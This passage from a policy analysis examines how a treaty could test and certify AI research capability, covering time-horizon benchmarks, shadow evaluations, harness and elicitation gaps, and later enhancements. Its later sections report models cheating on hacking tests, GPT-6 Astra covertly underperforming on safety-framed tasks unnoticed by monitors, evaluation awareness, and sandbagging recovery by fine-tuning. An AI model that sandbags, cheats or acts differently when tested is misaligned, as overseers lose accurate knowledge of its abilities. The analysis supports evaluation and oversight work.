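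METR did not consider any of its three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. That is a sensible way to form an expert opinion, but a government whose company's model was banned, or whose rival was allowed to keep one, would probably ask why the official test had so little influence on the decision.

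### Whose hours count

A time horizon is measured in the hours people take to do the tasks, so errors in those times carry over into the limit. METR treats the average time for each task as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeats the analysis without this assumption. If the times are all too long or too short by as much as individual people typically differ, the horizons move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model with a measured horizon of 20 hours could then have a corrected horizon of about 9 or 46 hours.

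People sometimes fail at tasks, but METR's averages include only their successful attempts. When ErnestScribbler accounted for the failures, horizons rose by 28–47%, so a model measured at 30 hours would instead measure between 38 and 44 hours. Statisticians could reasonably choose either method, and under a 40-hour limit that choice might determine whether the model is legal.

However, the horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every model's horizon but does not change the growth rate. Time horizons are therefore a better guide to how fast models are improving than to how capable a particular model is, but a treaty with a fixed limit depends on the capability of each model. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR's stronger professionals had worked on the harder tasks. If they had,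 that could distort the growth rate too.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined how task length relates to difficulty for AI, using METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes, but outside that range it rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of task length. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If negotiators used growth in the 2-to-30-minute range to predict when models would reach a 40-hour time horizon, their predicted date could be too early.

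The measured length of a task also depends on who is timed. METR's professionals come to each task without background knowledge, like a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knows the project would be faster, by up to ten times according to an estimate Naam cites. A 40-hour task in the suite could take four hours for an engineer at the company that built the model.

### Saturation, and what replaced the old tests

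Anthropic has long tested how much its models can speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Its best model made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of its automated tests of AI research, so they no longer helped rule out dangerous abilities. That same month, METR (2026) called its own newly enlarged test suite "nearly saturated".

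Saturation is a particular problem for a prohibition because inspectors lose the evidence they need to clear a model. If the longest tasks take a person 16 hours and a model solves nearly all of them, its horizon could be 30 hours or 300. To certify that its horizon is below 40 hours, inspectors need to test it on a good number of tasks that take a person at least that long and see it fail many of them.

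If three people each spent 40 hours on each of 30 such tasks, the inspectorate would need 3,600 hours of skilled work. For the 160-hour limit in the invented clause near the start, it would need 14,400 hours, or about eight years of one person's full-time work. Horizons have been doubling roughly every four months, so they could grow from 40 to 160 hours in about eight months. A well-funded agency could manage this, but it would have to prepare the tasks long before any model had to be tested on them and keep them secret until then.

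Developers have turned to other kinds of evidence. Anthropic now relies more on the trend in its combined index of test scores and on its staff's judgement, while OpenAI tracks how often agents succeed at its researchers' own tasks. METR has kept the time horizon and made the tests harder. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They think the abilities relevant to AI research are improving quickly and getting harder to measure.

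METR's update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and tasks that require judgement. In one of the new tasks, models had to design AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that progress on tasks with checkable answers continued at an exponential pace. A treaty body would need a way to combine these results, since a model could be far above a limit on coding and far below it on judgement.

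### From test tasks to research

METR lists several ways its tasks differ from real work. A program has to be able to score the result, which rules out most tasks that call for value judgements. The agent doesn't have to work with or compete against anyone. Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource or carry a severe penalty for mistakes. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin uses these differences to argue that the time horizon is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace skilled workers. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program checks it.

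Witkin goes too far in dismissing the measure, since models with longer horizons are plainly better at software work. But an AI researcher has to decide which experiment should get the chips, and a wrong choice can waste weeks. Anthropic's training-code task doesn't test that judgment, because what counts as better is set from the start and the model can measure its progress after every change. The rise from 3x to 52x is strong evidence that models have become very good at this kind of engineering, but it doesn't show whether they could have decided which model to train.

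One way to test the missing part is to have an AI write research papers and submit them to a conference. Sakana's AI Scientist did this in 2025, and one of its three papers scored high enough for acceptance at a workshop. But a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes, and reviewers are inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A second committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted.

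Kirgis and colleagues tried another method, which they call a shadow evaluation. They give an agent the main question from a good unpublished paper, then have one of the paper's authors review the result. The agent can't find the answer online, and the reviewer has spent months on the same question.

They did this with two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when models that work with tables are used on data that differ from the data they were built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for using the model, extra money for chips, its own computer and full web access. It could also send drafts to AI reviewers.

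The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Humans helped only with things like a software bug, a deadline extension and a rewrite for readability. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction about this had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. Both reviewers found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches.

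The reviewers gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the other paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They criticised badly chosen data, conclusions that did not follow from the evidence, and writing that was very hard to understand. One reviewer objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model without success and then concluded that no such signal could work.

The logs show how the agents went wrong. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent tried and abandoned six approaches within 14 hours, then spent most of the remaining time on a paper arguing that the task could not be done. AI reviewers repeatedly pointed out serious problems, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 budget unspent.

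These are failures of judgement that an automatically scored test could easily miss, because it rewards improvement on a goal someone else chose. A treaty meant to prohibit models able to run the whole research loop would need something like a shadow evaluation.

### What two papers can show

Two rejections are a very small sample. Before the experiment, the collaborators' median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. If that estimate was right and the two results were independent, there was a 49% chance that reviewers would reject both papers. To be 95% confident that the true chance of acceptance was below 10%, an inspectorate would need 29 rejections in a row. The model use would cost only $87,000, at $3,000 per paper, but it would be much harder to find 29 teams willing to share unpublished work and spend days reviewing an AI's version of it.

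Neither paper came close to acceptance, so the reviews are more informative than a count of two rejections. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold and saw much the same failures. Sol found a more realistic dataset than the first agent had, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The agents had six days to work on a question that had taken the authors months, and they had to submit a paper even if they had nothing to report. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which the team discloses as a possible bias. The team published the reviews and most of the records so that others can check its interpretation.

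The choice of model may be the biggest limitation for a treaty. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited the model's capabilities in frontier AI research. Opus 4.8 was also several releases behind the best models by November. The experiment is good evidence that a model's engineering skill and research judgement could be at different levels in mid-2026, but it can't establish how large the gap is in the newest models inside companies, which a treaty would most need to test.

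### How agents do on a company's own research tasks

Developers can also look at the work their researchers actually give to AI. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the agents' success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. A curve like METR's, drawn through the two October rates, crosses 50% at a little over two hours. This estimate is rough, but it is far below the 11.3 hours that METR's strictest scoring gave GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

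The average also combines very different success rates for different kinds of work. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them and 25% in writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Agents still had trouble with research judgement and planning experiments, and work that looked finished sometimes contained mistakes that took people a long time to correct.

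Naam compares such data with forecasts based on tests, using a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. He puts the horizon on real work at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on test scores are 41 and 33 times as long. The comparison isn't exact, because those estimates come from converting an index of ability into hours, not from testing the same models directly. But even if METR's human times were ten times too long for someone who knows the project, the estimates based on test scores would still be three to four times as long as the horizons on real work.

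On this evidence, a 40-hour limit on METR's tasks would prohibit models that can do only a few hours of a company's real research work at the same success rate. A state that mainly fears clearing models that should be prohibited might accept that. It could also set a higher limit on the tests, but nobody knows whether the ratio between task lengths on the tests and in real work will stay the same. Naam argues that the gap is widening.

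A company's real work would be a poor basis for the official test, even though it is closer to what the parties care about. The company chooses the tasks, estimates how long a person would need and has a large say in what counts as success. It could lower its score by giving agents vaguer instructions. Other governments would also want to see the tasks, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. OpenAI's data are more useful for checking whether a standard test still reflects real research than for replacing that test.

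### From research work to faster progress

Even a perfect test of open-ended research ability would not settle whether a model could greatly speed up AI development. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much frontier AI development depends on open-ended research rather than steady improvement on well-defined goals. If most progress comes from making training faster, cleaning data and trying thousands of small variations, a model could greatly speed up development even if it couldn't write a paper that a conference would accept.

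There is some evidence for this. METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled while people were still directing the research. In a survey at OpenAI, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep their best coding agents for three months. That is close to the threshold of Clymer and colleagues, which a company reaches when losing its agents would hurt more than losing half of its researchers. But the survey didn't require anyone to make this trade, and few of these researchers have had to work without their agents or without that many colleagues.

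Drafters therefore need a view of how AI progress happens before they can choose a test. If research is held back mainly by engineering, tests like METR's measure much of the relevant ability, and today's best models may already be near or above a 40-hour limit. If it is held back mainly by judgement, a limit based on shadow evaluations would have allowed both models that Kirgis and colleagues tested. A cautious treaty could use both kinds of test and restrict any model that exceeded the limit on either, though this would produce more false alarms.

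## Whether a low score shows a lack of ability

A model that stayed below the limit on every test would get a certificate based on its failures. Failures are weaker evidence than successes, because a model that completes a 40-hour research task without cheating can do that task, while a failure shows only that the model did not complete it with the tools, budget and instructions it was given.

Inspectors need to check successes too, because models sometimes cheat. *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, an article in The Decoder, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave hacking tasks to five leading models, and all of them cheated, in 7.8% to 14.1% of test runs. Once inspectors have set aside the runs with cheating, one clear success on a task too long to solve by guessing can prove that a model has an ability, while a single failure can't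 prove that it lacks it.

Bad luck explains some failures. If a model succeeds at a task in 5% of its attempts, it has a 74% chance of failing all six attempts in a test like METR's. A developer who runs it 100 times has a 99% chance of at least one success. Inspectors can reduce the role of luck by making more attempts, but this may not help if the model fails because the scaffold keeps losing its notes.

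A prohibition depends on the harder claim that the model lacks the ability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests generally cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) describes a company's evaluation of its own model as a lower bound on the model's ability, because someone with a better harness, more computing power or different ideas could get better results from the same model.

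Elicitation means trying to bring out a model's full ability in a test by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning. The elicitation gap is the difference between the ability a test shows and what the model could show with better elicitation. A gap can arise because the evaluator tried too little, because the developer wanted a low score, or because the model performed below its ability. Far more evidence exists about evaluators' effort than about the other two causes.

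### One model, 62.7% and 99.9%

On 3 September 2026, the non-profit ARC Prize published two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own method of managing context, the text and reasoning a model has available as it works. Although ARC-AGI-3 does not test AI research, the two results show how much a harness can change a score.

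ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that with the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The other harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. The two headline scores used different reasoning settings, but the gap was even larger when both used the "low" setting, with scores of 17.5% and 98.0%. The worse result also cost more, about $26,000 compared with $19,000, so high spending doesn't show that inspectors have tested a model well.

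ARC Prize has a good reason to keep the standard harness, since giving every company's model the same interface makes comparisons fair. But certifying that a model lacks an ability requires the best result anyone could reasonably get from it, and a fair comparison may not produce that result. If a treaty had prohibited models that score above 90% on these games, inspectors using the standard harness would have cleared Astra.

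### The gap on research and engineering tasks

Better elicitation can also make a large difference on tasks closer to AI research, but sometimes it makes none. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) presents a scaffold for long research projects and tests it on PaperBench, where agents reproduce machine-learning papers. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects results on programming tasks from tests that changed only the harness.

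In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised the number of tokens a model could use per attempt on seven tests. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes how raising the number of tokens affects time horizons for hacking tasks, measured here as the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's general scaffolds with the coding tools of Anthropic and OpenAI.

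| Test and model | What the testers changed | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| PaperBench, two models | A scaffold built for long research projects instead of the best earlier one | From 20.6% to 30.5%, and from 22.6% to 33.7% |
| Small set of programming problems (SWE-bench Verified Mini), Claude Sonnet 4.5 | A specialised programming scaffold instead of a general one | From 34% to 68% |
| Harder programming problems (SWE-bench Pro), Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic's Claude Code instead of a standard scaffold | From 45.9% to 55.4% |
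| The same harder problems, six models | Up to 30 million tokens per attempt instead of 16 million | Up 0.3 points on average |
| AISI's hacking tasks, leading models | 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million | Horizon up from about 2 hours to 14 |
| METR's time-horizon suite, Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code instead of METR's simple scaffold | No clear difference |

Running Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Code raised its score by almost ten points on the harder programming problems but made no clear difference on METR's suite. METR suggests that such tools are built for work in which a person checks in often, while its own tasks run without human input. A company's own scaffold is therefore not always the best one for testing its model.

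The gap between measured and true horizons varies too much for inspectors to correct for it with a fixed factor. If they assumed that every horizon could rise sevenfold, as on AISI's hacking tasks, then under a 40-hour limit they would have to refuse any model that measured above 5.7 hours. If they assumed no gap, as METR's result would suggest, they could clear a model with a true horizon several times the limit.

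### How much an evaluator has to spend

Longer tasks need larger token budgets. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for work that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. One of AISI's simulated attacks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 8 million, METR's usual budget for Claude Opus 4.5, would have recorded only failures on this task.

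Enforcing a 40-hour limit would therefore require expensive tests, but a government could afford them. At an assumed average price of $2 per million tokens, an attempt using a billion tokens would cost $2,000. Six attempts at each of 30 tasks would cost $360,000, which is small compared with the cost of training a leading model. Inspectors would also need enough time, since each attempt might run for days.

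A larger token budget raises a model's score only if the model can use the extra tokens. When METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 four times its usual budget in Claude Code, the measured time horizon barely changed. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually score higher at large budgets, where they solve harder tasks more reliably. If a treaty fixed the test budget at today's level, the tests could therefore underestimate the ability of each new generation by more than they did the last.

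Extra attempts can also raise a model's score. When McFadyen and colleagues let models submit more than one answer, the share of harder programming problems solved was 14.4 percentage points higher for the best answer than for the first. In half the runs, the testers told the model whether each answer was correct. A researcher trying to speed up a training program gets similar feedback by timing it, so inspectors can reasonably count the best of many attempts at such a task. If the task is to choose a promising research question, nobody can quickly tell which attempt was best, and counting the best one would overstate what the model could contribute.

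### A developer that wants a low score

Developers now have good reasons to correct a test that understates their models' abilities. In July, OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did badly on ARC-AGI-3. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company examined the harness and turned on two settings it uses in its own products. This raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output tokens.

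If a high score had meant a ban, OpenAI would have had little reason to look for the problem. It could have accepted the 13.3% without tampering with the model or lying. Inspectors using a generic harness would have had to find the two settings themselves, although OpenAI already knew its models worked best with them.

A dishonest developer could instruct a model to underperform. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report considers this possibility for tests of dangerous abilities. A developer could also limit a model's research ability, as Anthropic openly did with Claude Fable 5, and then submit the limited model for testing. A treaty body would then need to know whether the developer could restore that ability.

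Company policies offer treaty drafters little guidance on this problem. Stelling and colleagues quote one that promises to use prompting, fine-tuning and tools to avoid underestimating a model, but they found no evidence in it that this effort would match what malicious outsiders could do. A treaty could require developers to hand over the settings, tools and prompts that work best in their own research, and penalise them for leaving any out. This would help when developers are merely careless and make deliberate omission riskier, but inspectors would still have to test for settings that nobody mentioned.

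### Models that perform below their ability

A model is sandbagging when it conceals its true ability in a test. To do this selectively, it has to notice that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a speaker from the testing organisation Apollo Research recalls that an earlier model mentioned in perhaps 1% or 2% of cases that it might be in a test, and that the signs of awareness were significantly stronger in OpenAI's o3.

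In November 2026, METR published a comparison of 19 tests of whether models behave as intended and 36 tests of what they can do. It found that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Anthropic's Mythos has behaved as if it knew it was being tested without mentioning this in its written reasoning, so counting a model's remarks about being tested may miss some cases of awareness.

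A model that recognises a test won't necessarily do badly on it, and might even try harder. Models also guess "test" too often, as The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports. A model that believed it was always being tested would see no occasion outside a test to show its real ability. Inspectors could measure whether a model recognises the test as well as how it scores. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined this recognition in four models that worked as research assistants in a simulated AI lab.

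OpenAI measured underperformance on research tasks directly by giving GPT-6 Astra closely matched programming tasks, some presented as safety research and others as work on AI capabilities. In the results quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Astra met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria on the safety versions and about 16% on the capabilities versions. An inspectorate that used only the safety versions would have missed more than a third of the ability Astra showed on the capabilities versions.

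Instructions to be careful widened this gap by half. Marcus Williams, one of the researchers, says they have no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thinks a simpler explanation is that Astra treated the tasks as dubious and underperformed instead of refusing openly. GPT-5.6 Sol showed no such gap. The finding is good evidence that a score can depend on how testers describe a task, but not that models underperform strategically to pass safety tests.

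Inspectors also can't rely on a model's written reasoning to reveal underperformance. In most of the sessions where OpenAI's researchers first noticed it, Astra's reasoning contained no obvious decision to do less, and the company's monitors did not flag the behaviour. Redwood Research similarly considers low scores weak evidence in tests of whether models can act covertly, because models probably recognise these tests, may be poorly elicited and could underperform without anyone noticing.

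### Fine-tuning as a check

The most promising remedy for underperformance is to fine-tune a copy of the model on correct examples of the tested task and then test it again. Researchers began to study this in 2024 with password-locked models, which do badly on a task unless the input contains a password. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) traces these models to Greenblatt and colleagues. Researchers know such a model's true ability, so they can see how much of it a method recovers without the password.

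*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which one team prepared five models, two of which underperformed, and a second team had to identify them. Using prompts, transcripts and readings of the models' internal activity, the second team judged only one of the five correctly. When it could also train the models, it judged two correctly. But training on a single correct example of the tested task restored the full performance of every underperforming model.

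Detection was harder than recovery because the same training sometimes improved models with no hidden ability. An investigator accusing a developer of cheating needs to know whether the training revealed hidden ability or added new ability, but a prohibition based on ability may not depend on this distinction. If one worked example raises a model's score above the limit, anyone with the weights can do the same, and the danger is the same whatever the reason for the earlier score.

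However, fine-tuning can teach a model new abilities as well as reveal ones it already has. Training on ten examples probably brings out something the model could almost do already, while training on a million might create an ability it never had. The parties would have to agree on how much training counts as part of the test and keep the training examples separate from the tasks used for scoring.

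A later experiment by Ryd and colleagues gave similar results under harder conditions. According to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb*, fine-tuning on ten verified examples recovered 83% to 99% of performance on mathematics, science and programming. Reinforcement learning alone failed almost every time, but fine-tuning on a weaker model's answers first raised recovery to 88% to 99%. This is encouraging for inspectors who must judge models more capable than their own.

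Even so, recovering 83% of a model's true score would sometimes be too little. If the true score was 20% above the limit, the check would put the model just below it. Taylor and colleagues found that training on other tasks did not work, so inspectors would also need correct solutions to tasks like the ones they wanted to test. Ten solutions to 40-hour research projects would take about 400 hours of skilled work, and an open research question may have no agreed correct solution.

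Both experiments used questions with clear answers and models that researchers had made to underperform. Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be easier to restore than models that deliberately underperform without being made to. Their ten models, five of them from a practice round, are also too few to give a reliable success rate. An inspectorate should use the check whenever possible because it can expose a false low score, but a low score after the check does not prove that the model lacks the ability.

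### Other checks and the access they need

Inspectors can also compare a model with similar ones. METR judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max low-risk partly because it was an incremental improvement on GPT-5 and its estimated time horizon, 2 hours 42 minutes, was on trend. Even the top of the confidence interval was under six hours. If a new model matched the leading models at mathematics and programming but fell far behind them at AI research, inspectors would have good reason to investigate before certifying it. Comparison fails when every model has the same hidden problem, or when a new training method makes one model unlike the rest.

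Publishing the token budget for a test lets other governments judge how hard the inspectors tried. *Frontier Lag* (2026) says that a claim about a model's ability, if reported without the test conditions, is a claim about only one testing configuration. AISI recommends publishing a curve of results at rising budgets instead of one score. If the curve is still rising at the end, the score is a lower bound on the model's ability. If it has levelled off, more tokens are unlikely to help that model in that scaffold, though a better scaffold still might. Publishing every detail of the test may be unwise, because methods for bringing out dangerous abilities could help people misuse them.

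Using several independent teams reduces the risk that everyone overlooks the same setting. If each team had a 30% chance of missing the best setup, three teams working independently would all miss it only 2.7% of the time. In practice they would share tools and habits, so the risk would be higher. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends testing the same models with several scaffolds. It found that different scaffolds ranked models in similar order on a test of reproducing research (agreement of 0.85 out of 1), but not on a test of using websites (0.15). Even if the scaffolds agreed perfectly on the order, inspectors could not tell from it which models were above a fixed limit.

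| Check | Access that inspectors need | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the tested task | The weights, or a service that lets inspectors train a copy, plus correct solutions | The training recovers only part of the ability, or teaches a new one |
| Reading the model's internal activity | The weights and the running model's internal values | Methods work on one model and fail on another, and honest models can look suspicious |
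| Comparison with similar models | Results for several models and details of how developers trained them | All the models share the same problem, or the new one is unlike the rest |
| Published budgets and curves | Use of the model at large budgets, with complete records | A better scaffold would have achieved more |
| Independent teams | Separate use of the same model, with enough time and money for each team | The teams make the same mistakes |

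The last two checks are the easiest to arrange, because a company can let outsiders use its model without giving them the weights. They mainly address an evaluator's lack of effort. Dealing with a hostile developer or a model that underperforms requires deeper access, which rival governments will find much harder to grant.

### Whether an honest effort is enough

Supporters of ability limits can reply that the law rarely demands proof of a negative. Aviation authorities certify an airliner after prescribed tests and analyses, although nobody can prove that it will never crash. On this view, inspectors should be able to certify a model after a good-faith best effort. A treaty that demanded certainty would in effect ban every model, because none could pass.

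Testing does have to stop at some point. AISI points out that a budget set too high wastes money on tokens that reveal nothing new. It is working on "minimum informative budgets", which would help evaluators identify when more computing power no longer lets a model solve harder tasks. A treaty could adopt such a rule so that inspectors would not have to keep testing indefinitely.

The comparison with aircraft has other weaknesses. Engineers can measure a wing's strength by loading it until it breaks, but evaluators can't establish the highest score a model could reach, because someone may later find a better scaffold. A model may also behave differently when it is being tested, which an airliner doesn't. Volkswagen's diesel cars are a closer precedent. The company programmed them to recognise official emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. The cars passed, and the deception came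 to light after independent researchers had measured emissions on the road.

A rival government would find it hard to verify that inspectors tested a model in good faith, because that depends on what they intended. It could more easily check how many tokens they allowed, which scaffolds they tried, whether they fine-tuned a copy of the model, and how many teams took part. A treaty that specified these steps would give inspectors a standard they could meet and let other governments audit their work. It would need to let inspectors add new methods quickly, or the required testing would soon fall behind what developers could do.

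An effort of this kind is a reasonable basis for letting a company run a model on its own computers under monitoring, because a government can still intervene if the certificate proves wrong. It is a much weaker basis for letting the company publish the weights. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* recommends elicitation testing before any release that ends the developer's control, but even a thorough test could wrongly clear a model, and no one can take back published weights.

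## How a model gains ability after it has been certified

Published weights would be a problem even if inspectors had certified the model correctly. A certificate covers a fixed set of weights, but people keep finding ways to get more capability from the same weights. A model that was below the limit in March can exceed it by November without anyone repeating the main training run.

A post-training enhancement is a way of making a model more capable after its main training run, such as fine-tuning it, giving it tools or letting it use more computation per task. Inspectors can apply the enhancements they know about when they test a model, but people will keep inventing new ones for as long as the model is in use.

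### Four ways to improve a finished model

Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it, and some developers sell fine-tuning as a service to customers who don't have the weights. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) found that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. The paper puts the computing cost of training GPT-4 at around $50 million, so 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000. For a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, 0.01% is 10²⁰ FLOP. The 16 H100 chips that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored could do that in less than two hours.

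Collecting training examples can cost more than the computing needed to train on them. One method for improving a model's mathematical ability used about 0.001% of the compute from its original training, but it needed 800,000 human judgements of individual reasoning steps. At five seconds each, those judgements would take more than 1,100 hours.

Outsiders can sometimes fine-tune a model better than its own developer did. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) describes how researchers in China had Claude Opus 4.8 run fine-tuning experiments on a raw model in the Qwen family. On eight tests of reading long documents and following instructions, they raised the average score from 45.4 to 73.7, while the developer's finished version scored 62.8. However, they fine-tuned separately for each test and kept the best version each time, so no single model earned all eight scores.

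Any customer with a programmer can build new scaffolds and tools without access to the model's weights. The main costs are labour and extra running time. According to *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored almost twice as high on a set of programming problems with the best public scaffold as with a simple one.

AI models can write scaffolds too. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini wrote a scaffold for itself that raised its accuracy by 17 to 22 percentage points, and scaffolds by stronger models helped it more. An old model's ability could therefore rise each time a developer releases a better model that can write a scaffold for it.

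Anyone who can pay for more compute can let a model use more of it on each task. Davidson and colleagues describe a small programming model that made a million attempts at each problem. It outperformed a larger model that had taken about 100 times as much compute to train but made only a thousand attempts. This worked because each problem came with example tests that filtered out most of the bad programs, but few research questions come with such tests.

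Running many copies takes many chips, so it mainly benefits large developers and rich customers. It lets a company carry out more projects at once, but it doesn't necessarily make the model better at any one of them. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) gave an agent 24 hours for each of 14 machine-learning contests. A single agent won a medal in 55.7% of its runs, compared with 52.4% for three copies working independently and 33.3% for three copies that could message each other. The independent copies' best entries were slightly better than the single agent's, but the copies often failed to recognise which entry was best. The copies had to share one machine, so these results are weak evidence about a company with thousands of chips.

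### Measuring an enhancement in training compute

These gains are hard to compare, because ten points on a programming test and ten points on a mathematics test can represent very different improvements. Davidson and colleagues therefore use a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which training compute would have to rise to match an enhancement. If a model trained with compute *C* performs as well with the enhancement as a plain model trained with *C′*, then

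compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Suppose a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP scores 40%, and a new tool raises its score to 55%. If a model without the tool would need 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach 55%, the tool has a compute-equivalent gain of 5.

Most of the enhancements they studied in 2023 had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20:

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of running the model |
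|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times as high |
| An agent that explores several solutions and learns from its mistakes | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times as high |
| A second copy of the model, fine-tuned to pick the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times as high |
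| Fine-tuning on human demonstrations and preferences | Over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many language tests | About 0.3% | Unchanged |

These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because developers built most of these methods into their products long ago. The estimates were also rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on other researchers' published results. Often they could give only a lower bound, because they knew only that a small model with the enhancement had beaten a larger one without it.

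Where they extended a trend instead, small differences in the data could change the estimate greatly. In one case they assumed that a tenfold increase in training compute added 15 points on a question-answering test. An agent scaffold had raised the score by 39 points, so they estimated its gain as 10^(39/15), or about 400. If the tenfold increase had added 20 points, the estimate would have been about 90.

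A figure can also be high because extra training hardly helps on a particular test, rather than because the enhancement is powerful. Researchers who invent an enhancement tend to report the tests on which it does best. And if no model can do a task without tools, such as running an experiment, there is no plain model to compare with. This is a serious weakness for a treaty on AI research ability, because much of AI research consists of such tasks.

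### How large a margin would have to be

A treaty could still set a safety margin by measuring enhancements in equivalent training compute. Suppose inspectors convert each model's test results into the training compute a plain reference model would need to match them, and the parties prohibit any model whose converted figure is 10²⁶ FLOP or more. A model certified at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP could reach the limit if later enhancements are worth 5 times the training compute, as could one certified at 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP if they are worth 20 times.

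| Gain from later enhancements | Margin in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) | Highest level that inspectors could safely certify |
|---|---|---|
| 5x | log₁₀ 5 ≈ 0.7 | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 20x | log₁₀ 20 ≈ 1.3 | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The margin would require developers to stay one to two years of growth below the level that the parties consider dangerous. If developers quadruple their training compute every year, a factor of 5 is about 14 months of growth and a factor of 20 is about 26 months. Any allowance for errors in the test itself would be added to this.

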